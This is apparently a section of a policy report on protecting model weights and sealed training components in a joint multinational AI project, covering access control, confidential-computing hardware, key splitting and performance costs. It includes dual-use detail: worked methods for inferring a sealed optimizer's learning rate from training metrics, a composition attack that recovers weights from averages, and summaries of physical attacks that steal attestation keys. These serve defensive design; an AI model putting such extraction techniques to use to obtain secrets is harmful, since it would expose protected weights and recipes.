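| Submitted code | Whole programs | Whatever the review and filter keep from them | Code that copies a secret into its output | Architecture, optimizer and model-study teams |

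The project will probably need all three and should give each job the most restrictive one that can do the work. Submitted code is the riskiest, because a program that runs beside a sealed file can print its contents to the log or hide them in the last digits of a reported loss, and a reviewer may miss that. It is safer to give the program access only to the files its author may read and let it call the other components through the published interface.

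### OpenAI's research clusters in 2024

OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (June 2024) describes at a high level the supercomputers on which the company trained its models, including how it controlled its own staff's jobs. The paper is best read as a record of past practice, given its age.

Staff requested access through a service called AccessManager, which sent each request to the approvers named in a policy. Access to weight storage needed more than one approver, and the permission expired after a set time unless someone renewed it. GPT-4 suggested narrow roles so that staff didn't request broad ones out of convenience, and humans checked its suggestions.

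Jobs ran under Kubernetes, widely used software that assigns programs to machines. Before a job started, automatic policies checked what privileges and network access it had. A joint project could put its rights check at the same point. The network blocked all outgoing traffic except to destinations on a list, and some riskier tasks ran with extra isolation. Changes to the infrastructure's code needed several approvals.

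These controls make it harder for one employee, or a thief with one employee's password, to reach the weights. But a grant gave access to the storage itself, so its holder could copy the weights and keep the copy after the grant expired. In a joint project, only the weight custodians should be able to get such a grant. Everyone else should apply to use the weights through the platform.

OpenAI also allowed exceptions, with other safeguards to compensate, because research needs change quickly. Exceptions would be harder for five governments to manage than for one company, because an exception for one member's staff may expose another member's secret. The owner of the exposed part should therefore have to agree to the exception.

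### Weight enclaves and signed code

Companies have had little guidance on building such systems. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) found that the common security standards weren't designed for AI training and that laboratories either treat their clusters like ordinary data centres or improvise. It recommended adapting a catalogue of controls from NIST, the US standards agency, which Thiergart and colleagues did in their draft standard a month later.

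The design has two layers. The outer layer is a network with no outside connection. The inner layer consists of weight enclaves, isolated groups of machines that hold the weights and the minimum software needed to train, run or study the model. Each enclave stays within one building. Code must be tested and signed before it can run there. The draft also bans interactive coding environments, in which a researcher types a line and sees the result at once, and this ban makes repairs slower.

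Where possible, Thiergart and colleagues would process results before they leave the enclave, for example by combining many numbers into one or removing a model's written reasoning from its answers. This saves space under a cap on outgoing data and exposes less information.

Signing each piece of code isn't enough, because users can combine harmless pieces into a harmful whole. Suppose an approved operation reports the average of any stretch of weights. A user asks for the average of the first 1,000 weights, a, and of the first 999, b. The thousandth weight is then 1,000a − 999b, and the user can find the others the same way. The draft standard calls this a composition attack. It suggests either having the hardware accept operations only in an approved order or fusing them into larger units that someone has checked as a whole. It leaves open whether this is practical for training and for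 research on a model's internals.

Code that hasn't passed full human review can still run, but only in confined environments outside the enclaves. Thiergart and colleagues mainly intend this for AI systems that write and run their own experiments. The arrangement makes sense when the weights are the main secret. It suits a joint project less well, because theft of the sealed optimizer that trains Dr. Chen's small test model would be a much greater loss than theft of the model itself.

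The project could run every experiment with sealed parts inside the weight enclaves, but that would let far more code into them. It would probably be better to run small experiments in a separate set of enclaves that hold the sealed recipe but never the main model's weights. Signing rules would still apply there, and a reviewer's mistake would put the recipe at risk without exposing the weights.

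### Working out a sealed setting from its effects

Even if nobody ever opens a sealed component, people who use it can observe what it does. Take the simplest optimizer, with η for the learning rate and g for the gradient:

w′ = w − ηg

A user who sees a weight before and after the step, and knows its gradient, can rearrange this to get the learning rate:

η = (w − w′) / g

If a weight goes from 0.60000 to 0.59994 and its gradient was 0.2, the learning rate is 0.00006 / 0.2 = 0.0003. The user needs only one weight to calculate this and can check the answer on any other.

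Rounding the weights gives only limited protection. In a common two-byte format, the values between 0.5 and 1 are about 0.004 apart, so a change of 0.00006 usually disappears, but roughly one such weight in 65 will cross to the next value. If the user averages over a million weights with gradients of this size, the estimate is accurate to within about 1%.

So the platform should keep the weights to itself, but the loss can reveal the learning rate too. When a step is small, the loss on the same batch falls by approximately

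L − L′ ≈ η × ‖g‖²

where ‖g‖², the squared norm, is the sum of the squares of all the gradient's entries. Engineers routinely log the norm ‖g‖ to spot trouble. If it is 2 and the loss falls from 2.5000 to 2.4988, then η is about 0.0012 / 4 = 0.0003 again. The user has needed three numbers, all of them ordinary training metrics.

Withholding the norm doesn't fix this if the user can run their own optimizer. Suppose they take one step from the same checkpoint on the same batch, using a plain optimizer with a learning rate of 0.0001, and the loss falls by 0.0004. If the sealed optimizer made the loss fall three times as far, its learning rate is three times as high.

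The running averages that practical optimizers keep make the learning rate harder to infer. Adam, the best known of these adaptive optimizers, keeps two for each weight:

m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²

w′ = w − η · m̂ / (√v̂ + ε)

Here β₁ and β₂ set how slowly older gradients fade from the averages, ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero, and the hats mark a correction for both averages starting at zero. In the middle of a run, a user who knows only the latest gradient can't solve for η, because m and v also depend on earlier gradients.

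At the start of a run, though, a user can work out the learning rate η more easily with Adam than with the plain optimizer. After one step, the corrected averages are g and g², so m̂ / √v̂ is either 1 or −1. Every weight with a gradient well above ε in size therefore moves by η, and the user can find η from that change without knowing the gradient.

Later in the run, a user who controls the data can flush out the optimizer's history by repeatedly supplying batches that produce nearly the same gradient g. Then m settles at g, v settles at g², and each step is again close to η. With β₂ at 0.95, less than 1% of the old average v remains after 100 steps; with β₂ at 0.999, reaching 1% takes about 4,600 steps. The user can also submit a constant loss, which makes the gradient zero. Momentum keeps moving the weights, and ignoring ε and any other adjustments, each step is β₁/√β₂ times the previous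 one. With β₁ at 0.9 and β₂ at 0.95, the steps shrink by about 8% each time, which reveals a combination of the two settings.

Each of these calculations assumes that the user knows the optimizer's formula. Tinker's Adam, for instance, is identical to a public version, so anyone can practise the calculations on their own machine. If the project had invented a new optimizer, an outsider would first have to guess its formula, and a few dozen loss values would be little help.

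### What to withhold, and what that costs

The platform should return none of the following to someone who may use the optimizer but not read it:

- weights, adapters or the optimizer's running averages
- gradients, their norms or the current learning rate
- the loss on a batch the user chose, before and after a single step

The platform can return the loss on a fixed test set every few hundred steps, rounded to two or three decimal places. It should also prevent users from starting both a sealed optimizer and one of their own from the same checkpoint.

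Adding random noise to each reported loss is another option, but a weak one. Noise with a typical size of 0.01 hides a one-step drop of 0.0012. But if the loss keeps falling at that pace for 100 steps, it drops by 0.12, which a user can estimate to within about 12% from one noisy reading before and one after. A user can also repeat a job and average out the noise. The platform therefore has to count near-identical jobs per government as well as per person, since five colleagues can split the repeats among themselves.

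A job's running time can reveal how many weights the model uses, which is easy to overlook. If 100 chips of the kind Dr. Chen used process a million tokens in 1.5 seconds, they perform about 6 × 10¹⁶ operations. At six operations per weight for each token, that implies about ten billion weights in use. In some architectures, only part of the model processes each token, and this figure would show the size of that part. Reporting time and cost in coarse steps makes the estimate less exact.

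These restrictions work well for templates but not for a training API, because users need detailed results for each batch to compute their own loss, and the calculations above require the same detail. Under the access table, Member B's staff can read the architecture and the post-training methods. If they also worked out the optimizer's settings through the API, B would lack only the data mix, which D or E could supply, and the protection against two colluding members would fail.

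The simplest remedy is to give the post-training team an ordinary, published optimizer for its work through the API and let it use the sealed one only through templates, though the team's results may be slightly worse. The project should also assume that anyone who uses a component heavily will eventually learn its few numerical settings. It should therefore rely on sealing mainly to protect new methods and long data recipes, which take far more than a few numbers to describe.

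## Sealing weights and code inside confidential hardware

The training platform controls what researchers can open, but it doesn't stop the people who administer the machines from reading the weights in memory during a job. Confidential computing is meant to prevent this by running the job in a trusted execution environment (TEE), hardware that shields its own memory.

A TEE protects the weights from the people who run the machines, but not from a researcher whose approved program prints them. Protection against national staff therefore depends on which programs the members approve, and the hardware ensures that no other program gets the key.

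### What the hardware hides from its operator

On an ordinary server, a program called the hypervisor divides the machine into virtual machines, which each behave like a separate computer. Whoever controls the hypervisor can read all of them. In a confidential virtual machine, the processor encrypts the memory, so an administrator who copies it gets scrambled bytes. According to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), neither the hypervisor nor the host's operating system ever has the keys.

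Most of the arithmetic in training happens on graphics processors (GPUs), which are separate from the main processor and need their own protection. *GPU Travelling* (Zhao, Gu and colleagues, 2025) describes how NVIDIA's H100 provides it. A firewall in the GPU blocks outside attempts to read the GPU's memory. The GPU and the confidential virtual machine agree on secret keys, then exchange data through a region of ordinary memory that holds the data only in encrypted form.

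*Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) reports that the H100 encrypts neither its own memory nor its direct links to other GPUs, and that the next generation, Blackwell, encrypts both.

Protecting confidentiality is harder at scale. *The Serialized Bridge* (2026) describes confidential groups of up to eight Blackwell GPUs, so a cluster of 16,000 GPUs would need 2,000 groups. The network between servers lies outside the protected area. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* leaves the application to secure that traffic, so the training program has to encrypt gradients before sending them to another server. Even within a server, *The Serialized Bridge* found that a customer can't yet verify the software and routing tables that direct traffic between the GPUs.

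*Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes training a large model inside a single server's TEE as impractical and proposes checking the work afterwards. Training runs on ordinary accelerators, which record evidence as they go, and a TEE later recomputes samples of it. This could show the members that the host ran the agreed program. But the host could read the weights throughout the run, so this method doesn't solve the project's problem.

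### How a machine proves what it is running

An operator can claim to have put a program in a TEE without having done so. Attestation, a signed statement from the hardware saying which code is running and on what chip, lets the program's owner check. Bursell, in *Security for AI with Confidential Computing*, gives a simple version:

1. The chip computes a hash of everything in the protected memory. A hash is a short number that changes completely if even one character of the input changes.
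2. The chip signs the hash with a key that traces back to its manufacturer.
3. A verifier outside the machine checks the signature and compares the hash with that of the expected program.

The signature can be trusted only if nobody can copy the signing key. ITX, an experimental set of security features for chips from the British company Graphcore, shows one way to protect it. Vaswani, Volos and colleagues (2023), in *Confidential Computing within an AI Accelerator*, explain that a security chip on the board generates a random number the first time it starts and stores it where software that runs later cannot reach it. The chip derives its signing keys from that number. The manufacturer certifies the matching public keys but never sees the number.

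A GPU server produces two reports, one from the processor and one from the GPU, and the verifier has to check both. Chen, Dethise and colleagues (2024), in *Protecting Confidentiality, Privacy and Integrity in Collaborative Learning*, note that the hash in a confidential virtual machine's report typically covers only the first software to load. The virtual machine's owner can then log in and install other software without changing the report.

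The training system CITADEL++ closes both gaps. Each piece of software checks the hash of the next one before loading it, so verifying the first hash verifies the whole chain. A policy included in the attestation report disables the usual ways to log in. A joint project needs the same rule, since a single administrator with a login could change anything the members had checked.

### One training run for five states

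Suppose members A to E are about to train their main model, and leave aside for now that parts of the recipe are secret from some of them. First, auditors from each member compile the program from the same source code on their own machines, and they should all get the same file, bit for bit. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design for running finished models in TEEs, explains that if one party builds the program alone, the others can't be sure it matches the source they read. Every stage of the build has to be reproducible, including the packaging, which takes some engineering because build tools often insert things like the date.

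Each member then approves the program by having its auditors read the source code and sign a manifest. The manifest lists the outputs that may leave and the hashes of the program, settings and data.

The host's operator starts the program on the cluster. Each member can attest one coordinating machine, whose approved code attests the rest, instead of checking all 2,000 virtual machines. The coordinating machine creates a new key pair and puts the public key in its attestation report. Anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, but only the private key, which never leaves the TEE, can decrypt it.

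Each member runs a key service that compares the report with the manifest. If they match, the service encrypts its part of the weight key with the machine's public key and sends it. The operator passes the message along but can't read it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that an attacker could watch a program running in debug mode, so the service must refuse a machine in that mode. It also has to remove old versions from its list. Otherwise, someone could start a version with a known flaw, and the service would still send its part of the key.

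Once the key is assembled inside the TEE, the program decrypts the data and trains. It encrypts each checkpoint before writing it to disk, so the host's storage never holds readable weights. In ITX, every party contributes a random number, and the security chip combines them into the checkpoint key. Nobody can resume the run from a checkpoint until every party agrees. In a joint project, this would let one departing member block a run that had cost billions, so a majority should be enough to resume it.

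ITX encrypts the finished model for the recipients listed in the manifest. A joint project should list only other approved programs there, such as the one that tests the model, and never a member.

A cluster of this size probably breaks down several times a day, and the program needs the key again after each restart. The key services therefore have to release it automatically for a hash they already have on record. Otherwise 16,000 GPUs would sit idle while officials in five capitals approved each restart. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping a key service offline until someone needs it, but that suits a finished model in storage better than a run in progress. The cluster also needs a connection to the services even if it is cut off from the internet. A dedicated line that carries only attestation reports and keys would be enough.

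Vaswani and colleagues report a headline overhead of less than 5%. They measured 3% on their largest model, which took 1,123 seconds to train instead of 1,089, and 58% on their smallest, mostly because setting up the TEE took a fixed amount of time and the training was short. But they tested small image-recognition models on a single chip, the links between chips were unencrypted, and restarting from a checkpoint didn't work yet. ITX is good evidence that parties who distrust each other can follow these steps, but weak evidence about the speed of a large cluster.

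### Splitting the key so that any three members can use it

If one member held the weight key, that member could decrypt a stolen checkpoint at home. Secret sharing prevents this by splitting the key into shares that are useless unless a set number are combined. The standard method, published by Adi Shamir in 1979, hides the key in a polynomial.

Take a tiny key, 29, and do all the arithmetic modulo 97, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing by 97. For a scheme in which any three of five members can recover the key, choose two random numbers, here 17 and 5, and form a quadratic:

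f(x) = 29 + 17x + 5x² (mod 97)

Each member receives the value of f at one point.

| Member | x | 29 + 17x + 5x² | Share (mod 97) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 51 | 51 |
| B | 2 | 83 | 83 |
| C | 3 | 125 | 28 |
| D | 4 | 177 | 80 |
| E | 5 | 239 | 45 |

Three points determine a quadratic, and the key is its value at x = 0. For A, B and C, the formula is

key = 3 × f(1) − 3 × f(2) + f(3) = 153 − 249 + 28 = −68

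and adding 97 gives 29. Other groups of three use different multipliers. For A, C and E they are 14, 23 and 61, so the sum is 714 + 644 + 2,745 = 4,103, which also leaves a remainder of 29.

A and B can't recover the key alone. If they put their shares into the first formula, they find only that the key equals C's share plus 1. C's share could be any number from 0 to 96, so the key could be too, and they have learned nothing about it. A real key is 256 bits long and needs a much larger prime than 97, but the method is the same.

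Three is a sensible threshold for this project because its plan for dividing the recipe already assumes that two members might collude. Two members can't decrypt the weights together, and if two refuse to take part or leave, the other three can continue but would have to renew the shares. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) describes a stricter arrangement, shared model governance, in which every party must agree before the model can be trained or used.

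If one person chose the quadratic, that person would know the key. Instead, each member can choose a random quadratic and send every other member one point on it. Each member then adds up the points it holds, including its own, to get its share. The key is the sum of the five constant terms, and nobody has seen that sum. *Fully Homomorphic Encryption for Statistical Modeling* (2026) describes a jointly made key for three sites that fit a statistical model together, but all three sites have to help with decryption.

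Those sites also compute directly on the encrypted numbers. If that worked for large models, nobody would have to decrypt the weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic judged in 2025 that the technique wasn't mature enough for AI models at the scale and speed required, so the approved program inside the TEE still has to combine the key shares. If an ordinary computer combined them, whoever ran it would end up with the key.

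Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* describes distributing parts of the encrypted weights. Splitting the decryption key into shares is more convenient, because each share is about 32 bytes long and the encrypted weights can stay in ordinary storage.

Splitting the key among five services also fixes a weakness in designs with a single key service. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that anyone who can edit that service's rules can in effect decrypt the model by adding a rule giving themselves access. With five services, one corrupt administrator can give away only one share of the key. However, three members acting together can still approve a program that exports the weights, and the hardware will run it.

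### Approving code that most members may not read

ITX expects its parties to read the source before approving it. If all five members did so, A's auditors would see the data mix and D's would see the optimizer, so the recipe would no longer be divided by the time training began.

*Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025), from the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI, notes that a TEE doesn't keep the first program secret, because the processor needs that program in unencrypted form to start it. Developers can work around this by starting with a small open program that fetches the rest in encrypted form. Pattern Labs and Anthropic use the same idea for finished models. Their first program is a general-purpose loader that contains no secrets, and the architecture and weights arrive later in encrypted form.

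A joint project could split its training program along these lines. All five members would audit the open loader. Each sealed component would go only to the members whose staff may read it, so A and B would check the architecture, and D and E the data mix. The manifest would list each sealed component's hash, which identifies the file without describing it. Companies already make similar agreements. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* describes parties agreeing on signed files, permitted network paths, logging rules and the conditions for releasing keys, usually without unrestricted access to each other's source code. It adds that high-assurance deployments may still need a source review.

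D and E now have to let code they have never read run on their data. CITADEL++ addresses almost exactly this situation, for example when hospitals own the datasets and a company owns the model and keeps its training code secret. The secret code runs in a sandbox, a confined process that has no network connection and can communicate only with the open service code that started it. The service code starts a clean process for each round of training, so the secret code can't accumulate patient records over time.

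A joint project could reuse the sandbox from CITADEL++, but not its second defence, which adds random noise to the gradients to hide what they reveal about any one patient. This noise doesn't hide a data mix. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that it also makes large models noticeably less accurate, and they let users switch it off. CITADEL++ also returns the trained model to its owner, whereas nobody should receive the model in a joint project.

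Even without noise, the sandbox makes it much harder for A and B to smuggle out the data mix through the architecture code, though the code could still hide information in its results.

### What an approved program can still reveal

Suppose a researcher from member C submits a program to study how the model stores facts, and one line near the end writes the weights to the results folder. The reviewers miss that line and approve the program. Its hash matches the manifest, the machine attests correctly, and the members' key services release their shares. Although all the hardware works as designed and the TEE keeps the host's administrators out for the whole run, C receives the weights with the results.

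| Attempt | Does the hardware stop it? | What else the project needs |
|---|---|---|
| An administrator copies a machine's memory | Yes | No logins to the protected program |
| The host's police take the disks | Yes, since they hold only encrypted files | Key shares held outside the host state |
| Someone alters the program before it starts | Yes, since its hash no longer matches | Key services that check every report |
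| A researcher runs an unapproved program | Yes, since it never gets the key | An up-to-date list of approved hashes |
| A researcher's approved program prints the weights | No | Code review and limits on output |
| Three members approve a program that exports the weights | No | A political remedy |
| Technicians in the building attach probes to the hardware | Only partly | Guards and inspectors |

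The members should approve only programs that do one narrow job or that confine whatever code they accept. If they approved a program that runs any file a researcher gives it, any researcher could read the weights, even though the hash would be right every time and the attestation reports would be true.

Training jobs built from fixed templates fit the first description, so the members can approve the program behind them once. New research code has to go through the second kind. Five governments can't read hundreds of jobs a day, so they would have to let the secretariat's reviewers sign code on their behalf and set the key services to accept those signatures. A reviewer could then release the weights with one careless or dishonest signature. The project should treat reviewers as strictly as the weight custodians and require two reviewers, citizens of different members, to sign the code.

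GPU Travelling, a system that Zhao and colleagues built for parties with separate private datasets, shows that a design can protect the data while exposing the training code. A confidential virtual machine called the orchestrator runs the training. All parties can inspect its code beforehand, but none can access it once it is running. When the orchestrator needs data, it gives control of the GPU to one party's virtual machine, which copies a batch directly into the GPU's memory and returns control. The orchestrator then changes the communication keys, and it erases the batch before another party uses the GPU.

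This protects each party's data from the others, but a party in control of the GPU can read everything in the GPU's memory, including the model. Zhao and colleagues accept this because they aim to protect datasets. They suggest that a change to the GPU's firmware could limit each party to the area set aside for its data. Without that change, member D of a joint project could copy the weights whenever it delivered a batch.

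The orchestrator is still worth copying, because nobody can log in to it and everyone has read its code. The prototype used one GPU because, at the time, NVIDIA's system couldn't assign several to a confidential virtual machine. *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026) reports that this is now possible.

### Owners, operators and host states

NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* divides the work among several parties and states what each should never hold. The model provider defines the approved program and the conditions for releasing keys. The platform operator runs the building, servers and network, but gets no model keys or readable weights. The key-release authority checks the evidence and by default can't administer the machines. Application developers don't get keys or readable weights either.

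Most of these roles have an obvious holder in a joint project. A company in the host state would be the platform operator, the members' five key services would together be the key-release authority, and national staff would roughly be the application developers. The model provider is the difficult role, because NVIDIA says its design doesn't protect against a malicious program supplied by the provider. That is reasonable when the provider is a company with no reason to steal its own model, but in a joint project the provider is the five members, and each of them might want to steal it.

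Protecting weights and code is much simpler when they have a single owner, as OpenAI for Countries shows. Under this programme, OpenAI works with foreign governments on AI infrastructure. In its security statement, it promises that no person or organization will get access to its models, intellectual property or information systems without its direct approval. It also says that it uses hardware-backed security and will assess the risks before each deployment, because some models may be unsuitable for some locations. A country can therefore host the infrastructure without getting the weights.

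This is probably the closest current case to a host state being denied the weights, but the host is a partner of the model's owner. Its officials don't write training code, and OpenAI alone decides who gets access. A joint project has to keep the weights from the host even though the host votes on every approval and its researchers write some of the code.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest that the owner of a model with dangerous capabilities might want the weights sealed, even from itself, from the start of training. The owner could train on well-guarded ordinary servers and destroy the readable copy afterwards, or train inside a TEE from the beginning. They leave the design of the second option to others. A joint project needs to train inside a TEE, because the host's operator would have the readable weights during an ordinary training run.

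Encryption doesn't stop the host from cutting the power or refusing to start a job. Sardar (2025), in *Security Considerations for Confidential Computing*, adds that customers of a cloud company have to trust the company about where a machine is, and in most cases also have to trust any start-up software that they can't rebuild from source. Members could verify the machine's location by sending inspectors to the building.

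Physical access is a more serious threat. *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Mahhouk and colleagues, 2025) points out that TEEs are explicitly not meant to withstand attackers who have it. Chipmakers assume that the company running the data centre won't attack its own hardware, but a host state that wanted the weights could have months of unsupervised access to the machines.

Every member also has to trust the chipmaker, whose certificates make the attestation reports credible. Intel, AMD and NVIDIA are all American, and a government that compelled one of them to certify a false key could make an unprotected machine look protected. This matters most if the United States is a member, but a purely European project that buys the same chips would depend on these companies just as much.

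ANSSI's overall view is that confidential computing has vulnerabilities and lacks security certifications, but still adds significant defence in depth. That makes it worth using in a joint project, but not as a substitute for guards from several members at the door.

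## What confidential hardware costs in speed and where it fails

Confidential hardware makes a training run longer, mainly because it has to encrypt data and instructions when they leave a chip and decrypt them when they arrive. The arithmetic barely slows down. *The Serialized Bridge* measured large matrix multiplications on a B300, one of NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs, at 99.8% of normal speed with the protection on.

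### Why training slows down more than inference

Running a finished model, known as inference, sends little data off the chips. The weights load once and stay in the GPU's memory, and each new token takes up only a few bytes. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* reports that a large model on B300s lost 1–7.5% of its throughput. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* found losses of 1–3% with carefully configured software, but 30–40% with standard software, which is designed on the assumption that copying data is fast.

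Training involves far more traffic. In a common arrangement called data parallelism, every GPU holds a copy of the model and works on different text. The GPUs must average their gradients before any of them can update its copy. In confidential mode, they must also encrypt each message and attach an authentication tag, a number that lets the receiver detect tampering.

*Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2025) counts the cryptographic operations needed to combine gradients across GPUs. The GPUs usually pass their gradients around a ring. With four GPUs, each one splits its gradient into four chunks. In each of the first three rounds, every GPU sends a chunk to its neighbour, which adds its own values for that chunk. Each GPU then holds the finished sum for one chunk, and three more rounds pass the sums on to all the others.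 With n GPUs, this takes 2(n − 1) rounds. In every round, each GPU encrypts the chunk it sends and decrypts the one it receives, so it performs 4(n − 1) cryptographic operations in total.

Training software makes this worse by splitting the gradient into pieces and starting a separate exchange for each piece as soon as it is ready. On ordinary hardware this saves time, because the transfer overlaps with the rest of the calculation. If there are k exchanges in a training step, each GPU performs

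4k(n − 1)

cryptographic operations. GPT-2 XL, a language model from 2019 with 1.5 billion weights, needs 142 exchanges, which makes 4 × 142 × 3 = 1,704 operations per step on four GPUs. A small image-recognition model with five exchanges needs only 60.

Without protection, these exchanges took up at most 2.6% of a training step for GPT-2 XL. With protection, the step took 41.6 times as long on four GPUs and 81.8 times as long on eight. The average across six models was 8.68 times as long on four GPUs and 16 times as long on eight.

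Lee and colleagues then made the pieces larger, which cut the number of exchanges from about 142 to nine. Each exchange took 1.6 times as long, but the total time spent on cryptography fell by 90%. Training GPT-2 XL still took 3.03 times as long as on unprotected GPUs. Sharded training, in which each GPU stores only part of the weights and fetches the rest when it needs them, was only 21% slower on two GPUs. That result is more relevant to a joint project, because a leading model is far too large for each GPU to hold a full copy.

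All of these multi-GPU figures come from an emulation. NVIDIA hadn't released suitable drivers, so Lee and colleagues wrote their own encryption software and ran it on GPUs in normal mode. They checked it against a real H100 in confidential mode, and the times for language models differed by 1.3% on average. But that check used a single GPU, so it left out the traffic between GPUs that caused most of the slowdown. Blackwell encrypts that traffic in hardware, which should be faster. GPT-2 XL also processed only one example per GPU at a time, so the GPUs did little arithmetic relative to the encryption. The 41-fold slowdown shows how slow untuned software can be, but it is a poor guide to how a modern cluster would perform.

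### Measurements on real eight-GPU servers

Two teams outside NVIDIA have since trained larger models on real servers. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* used eight B200s. A model with 41 billion weights took 15.8 seconds per training step with protection and 13.95 without, an increase of 13%. For a model of similar size that uses only some of its weights for each token, the increase was 11%. When the first model did much of its arithmetic with one-byte numbers, the increase rose to 24%, because the calculation shrank but the messages between GPUs didn't.

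Verma and Drean (2026), in *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?*, measured larger losses. Confidential computing cut throughput by 21% when they fine-tuned all the weights of a 70-billion-weight model on eight B300s, and by 18% for a smaller model on eight H200s, from the previous generation. When they trained only a LoRA adapter, the losses were about 30% on the B300s and 32% on the H200s, because each step involved less arithmetic and the fixed delays took up a larger share of the time. They made one run in each mode, so small differences mean little. Their company, Tinfoil, sells confidential AI services, so it has no obvious reason to exaggerate the slowdown.

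The two teams explain the delay differently. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* attributes all of it to encrypted traffic between GPUs. Verma and Drean found that each small exchange took 10–15 microseconds longer on Blackwell and 9–13 microseconds longer on the older H200, which doesn't encrypt that traffic. They conclude that most of this delay comes from setting up each exchange. If they are right, engineers can recover some of the lost time by sending fewer, larger messages, as Lee and colleagues did.

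Confidential mode also removes a shortcut on Blackwell, where the switch that connects the GPUs can normally add up their gradients. The switch is outside the protected area and can't read the gradients, so the GPUs have to add them up.

The table converts these results into days added to a run that would take 100 days without protection. Steps that each take 21% longer add 21 days, but a 21% loss of throughput adds 27, because 100 / 0.79 is about 127.

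| Source | Training job | GPUs | Measured effect | Days added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | Average of six models, default settings | 4, emulated | 8.68 times as long | 768 |
| Lee and colleagues | GPT-2 XL, default settings | 4, emulated | 41.6 times as long | 4,060 |
| Lee and colleagues | GPT-2 XL, tuned | 4, emulated | 3.03 times as long | 203 |
| Lee and colleagues | GPT-2 XL, sharded | 2, emulated | 21% longer | 21 |
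| *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance* | 41 billion weights, two-byte numbers | 8 B200s | 13% longer | 13 |
| *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance* | 41 billion weights, one-byte numbers | 8 B200s | 24% longer | 24 |
| *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance* | 43 billion weights, partly used per token | 8 B200s | 11% longer | 11 |
| Verma and Drean | Fine-tuning all weights | 8 B300s | 21% less throughput | 27 |
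| Verma and Drean | Fine-tuning all weights | 8 H200s | 18% less throughput | 22 |
| Verma and Drean | LoRA adapter | 8 B300s | 30% less throughput | 42 |
| Verma and Drean | LoRA adapter | 8 H200s | 32% less throughput | 48 |

For traffic inside a server, 11 to 27 days is a reasonable range for a well-tuned main run. Small experiments may slow down more. If Dr. Chen's 80-minute job lost 30% of its throughput, it would take 114 minutes, and she could run perhaps one or two fewer experiments a day.

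### What happens between servers

None of these measurements covers a cluster of thousands of chips. When a run uses more than one server, gradients have to travel over a network, and confidential mode blocks the usual direct route from the GPU to the network card. According to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, data instead goes from the GPU to its own server's processor, across the network to the other server's processor, and then to the other GPU. Lee and colleagues expect encryption on the processors to become the main bottleneck at this scale.

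A rough calculation for the hypothetical model with one trillion weights, trained on 16,000 GPUs with 16 million tokens per step, shows how much this could matter. At six operations per weight per token and 400 trillion operations per second per GPU, the arithmetic for each step takes 15 seconds. If each GPU is responsible for the gradients of four billion weights, at two bytes each, it has 8 gigabytes to average. Averaging them around a ring means sending nearly twice that amount. This would take about a third of a second on an ordinary network link running at 50 gigabytes per second, and most of that time would overlap with the arithmetic.

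Verma and Drean measured only 4 to 11 gigabytes per second on the usual fast path from the processor to a B300 in confidential mode. At those speeds, sending 16 gigabytes takes 1.5 to 4 seconds, or 10–27% of the step if none of it overlaps with the arithmetic. Together with the delays inside each server, this might add 20 to 55 days to a 100-day run. Good overlap would reduce the delay, but it could be considerably longer for a model that swaps activations between servers in every layer.

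Restarts also add time. If the cluster breaks down three times a day and starting and attesting 2,000 confidential virtual machines takes five extra minutes each time, the project loses another 1% of its time. Abecassis and colleagues project that a leading training run in 2028 will cost $6.6 billion. If most of that pays for chip time, a 20% longer run would cost about $1.3 billion more.

Newer hardware may narrow the gap. NVIDIA's Rubin generation extends encryption to a rack of 72 GPUs, according to VentureBeat, so 16,000 GPUs would form about 220 protected groups instead of 2,000. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* promises performance comparable to unencrypted operation. On 21 October 2026 the company launched Confidential Bare Metal, which lets developers of leading models protect their models and data on dedicated servers in other companies' data centres, according to Sina's *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据*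 (2026). These are product announcements, so a project should test several hundred servers together before it promises its members a completion date.

### Physical attacks for under $1,000

The members would be relying on a guarantee that researchers have already broken in the laboratory. In October 2025 a team from Purdue University and the Georgia Institute of Technology published *TEE.fail*, an attack on servers with current DDR5 memory. According to SecurityWeek, the attack requires physical access to the machine and a device that observes the traffic between the processor and its memory. The device's off-the-shelf parts cost under $1,000, according to The Hacker News (2025). Earlier estimates for such equipment ran to about $170,000.

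The team extracted secret keys from Intel's and AMD's systems for confidential virtual machines, including attestation keys, some from fully updated machines that still counted as trusted. With a stolen attestation key, the team could also run AI programs on an NVIDIA GPU with no protection while the machine appeared to pass its checks.

*TEE.fail* was the latest of three new physical attacks that Wombatech (2025) described. Intel and AMD don't plan to issue mitigations for it, according to SC Media, so a joint project can't expect an update to fix it.

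Software attacks have a longer history. A timeline by Unmitigated Risk includes CacheWarp in 2023, the first software attack to defeat the integrity protection in AMD's system, and HyperTheft in 2024, which extracted a model's weights. In February 2025 Google found a flaw that let an attacker load malicious low-level code onto AMD processors. Chipmakers can often fix such flaws, so the members' key services should refuse any machine whose attestation report shows outdated software, though this wouldn't have stopped *TEE.fail*.

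### What the host state can do with custody of the machines

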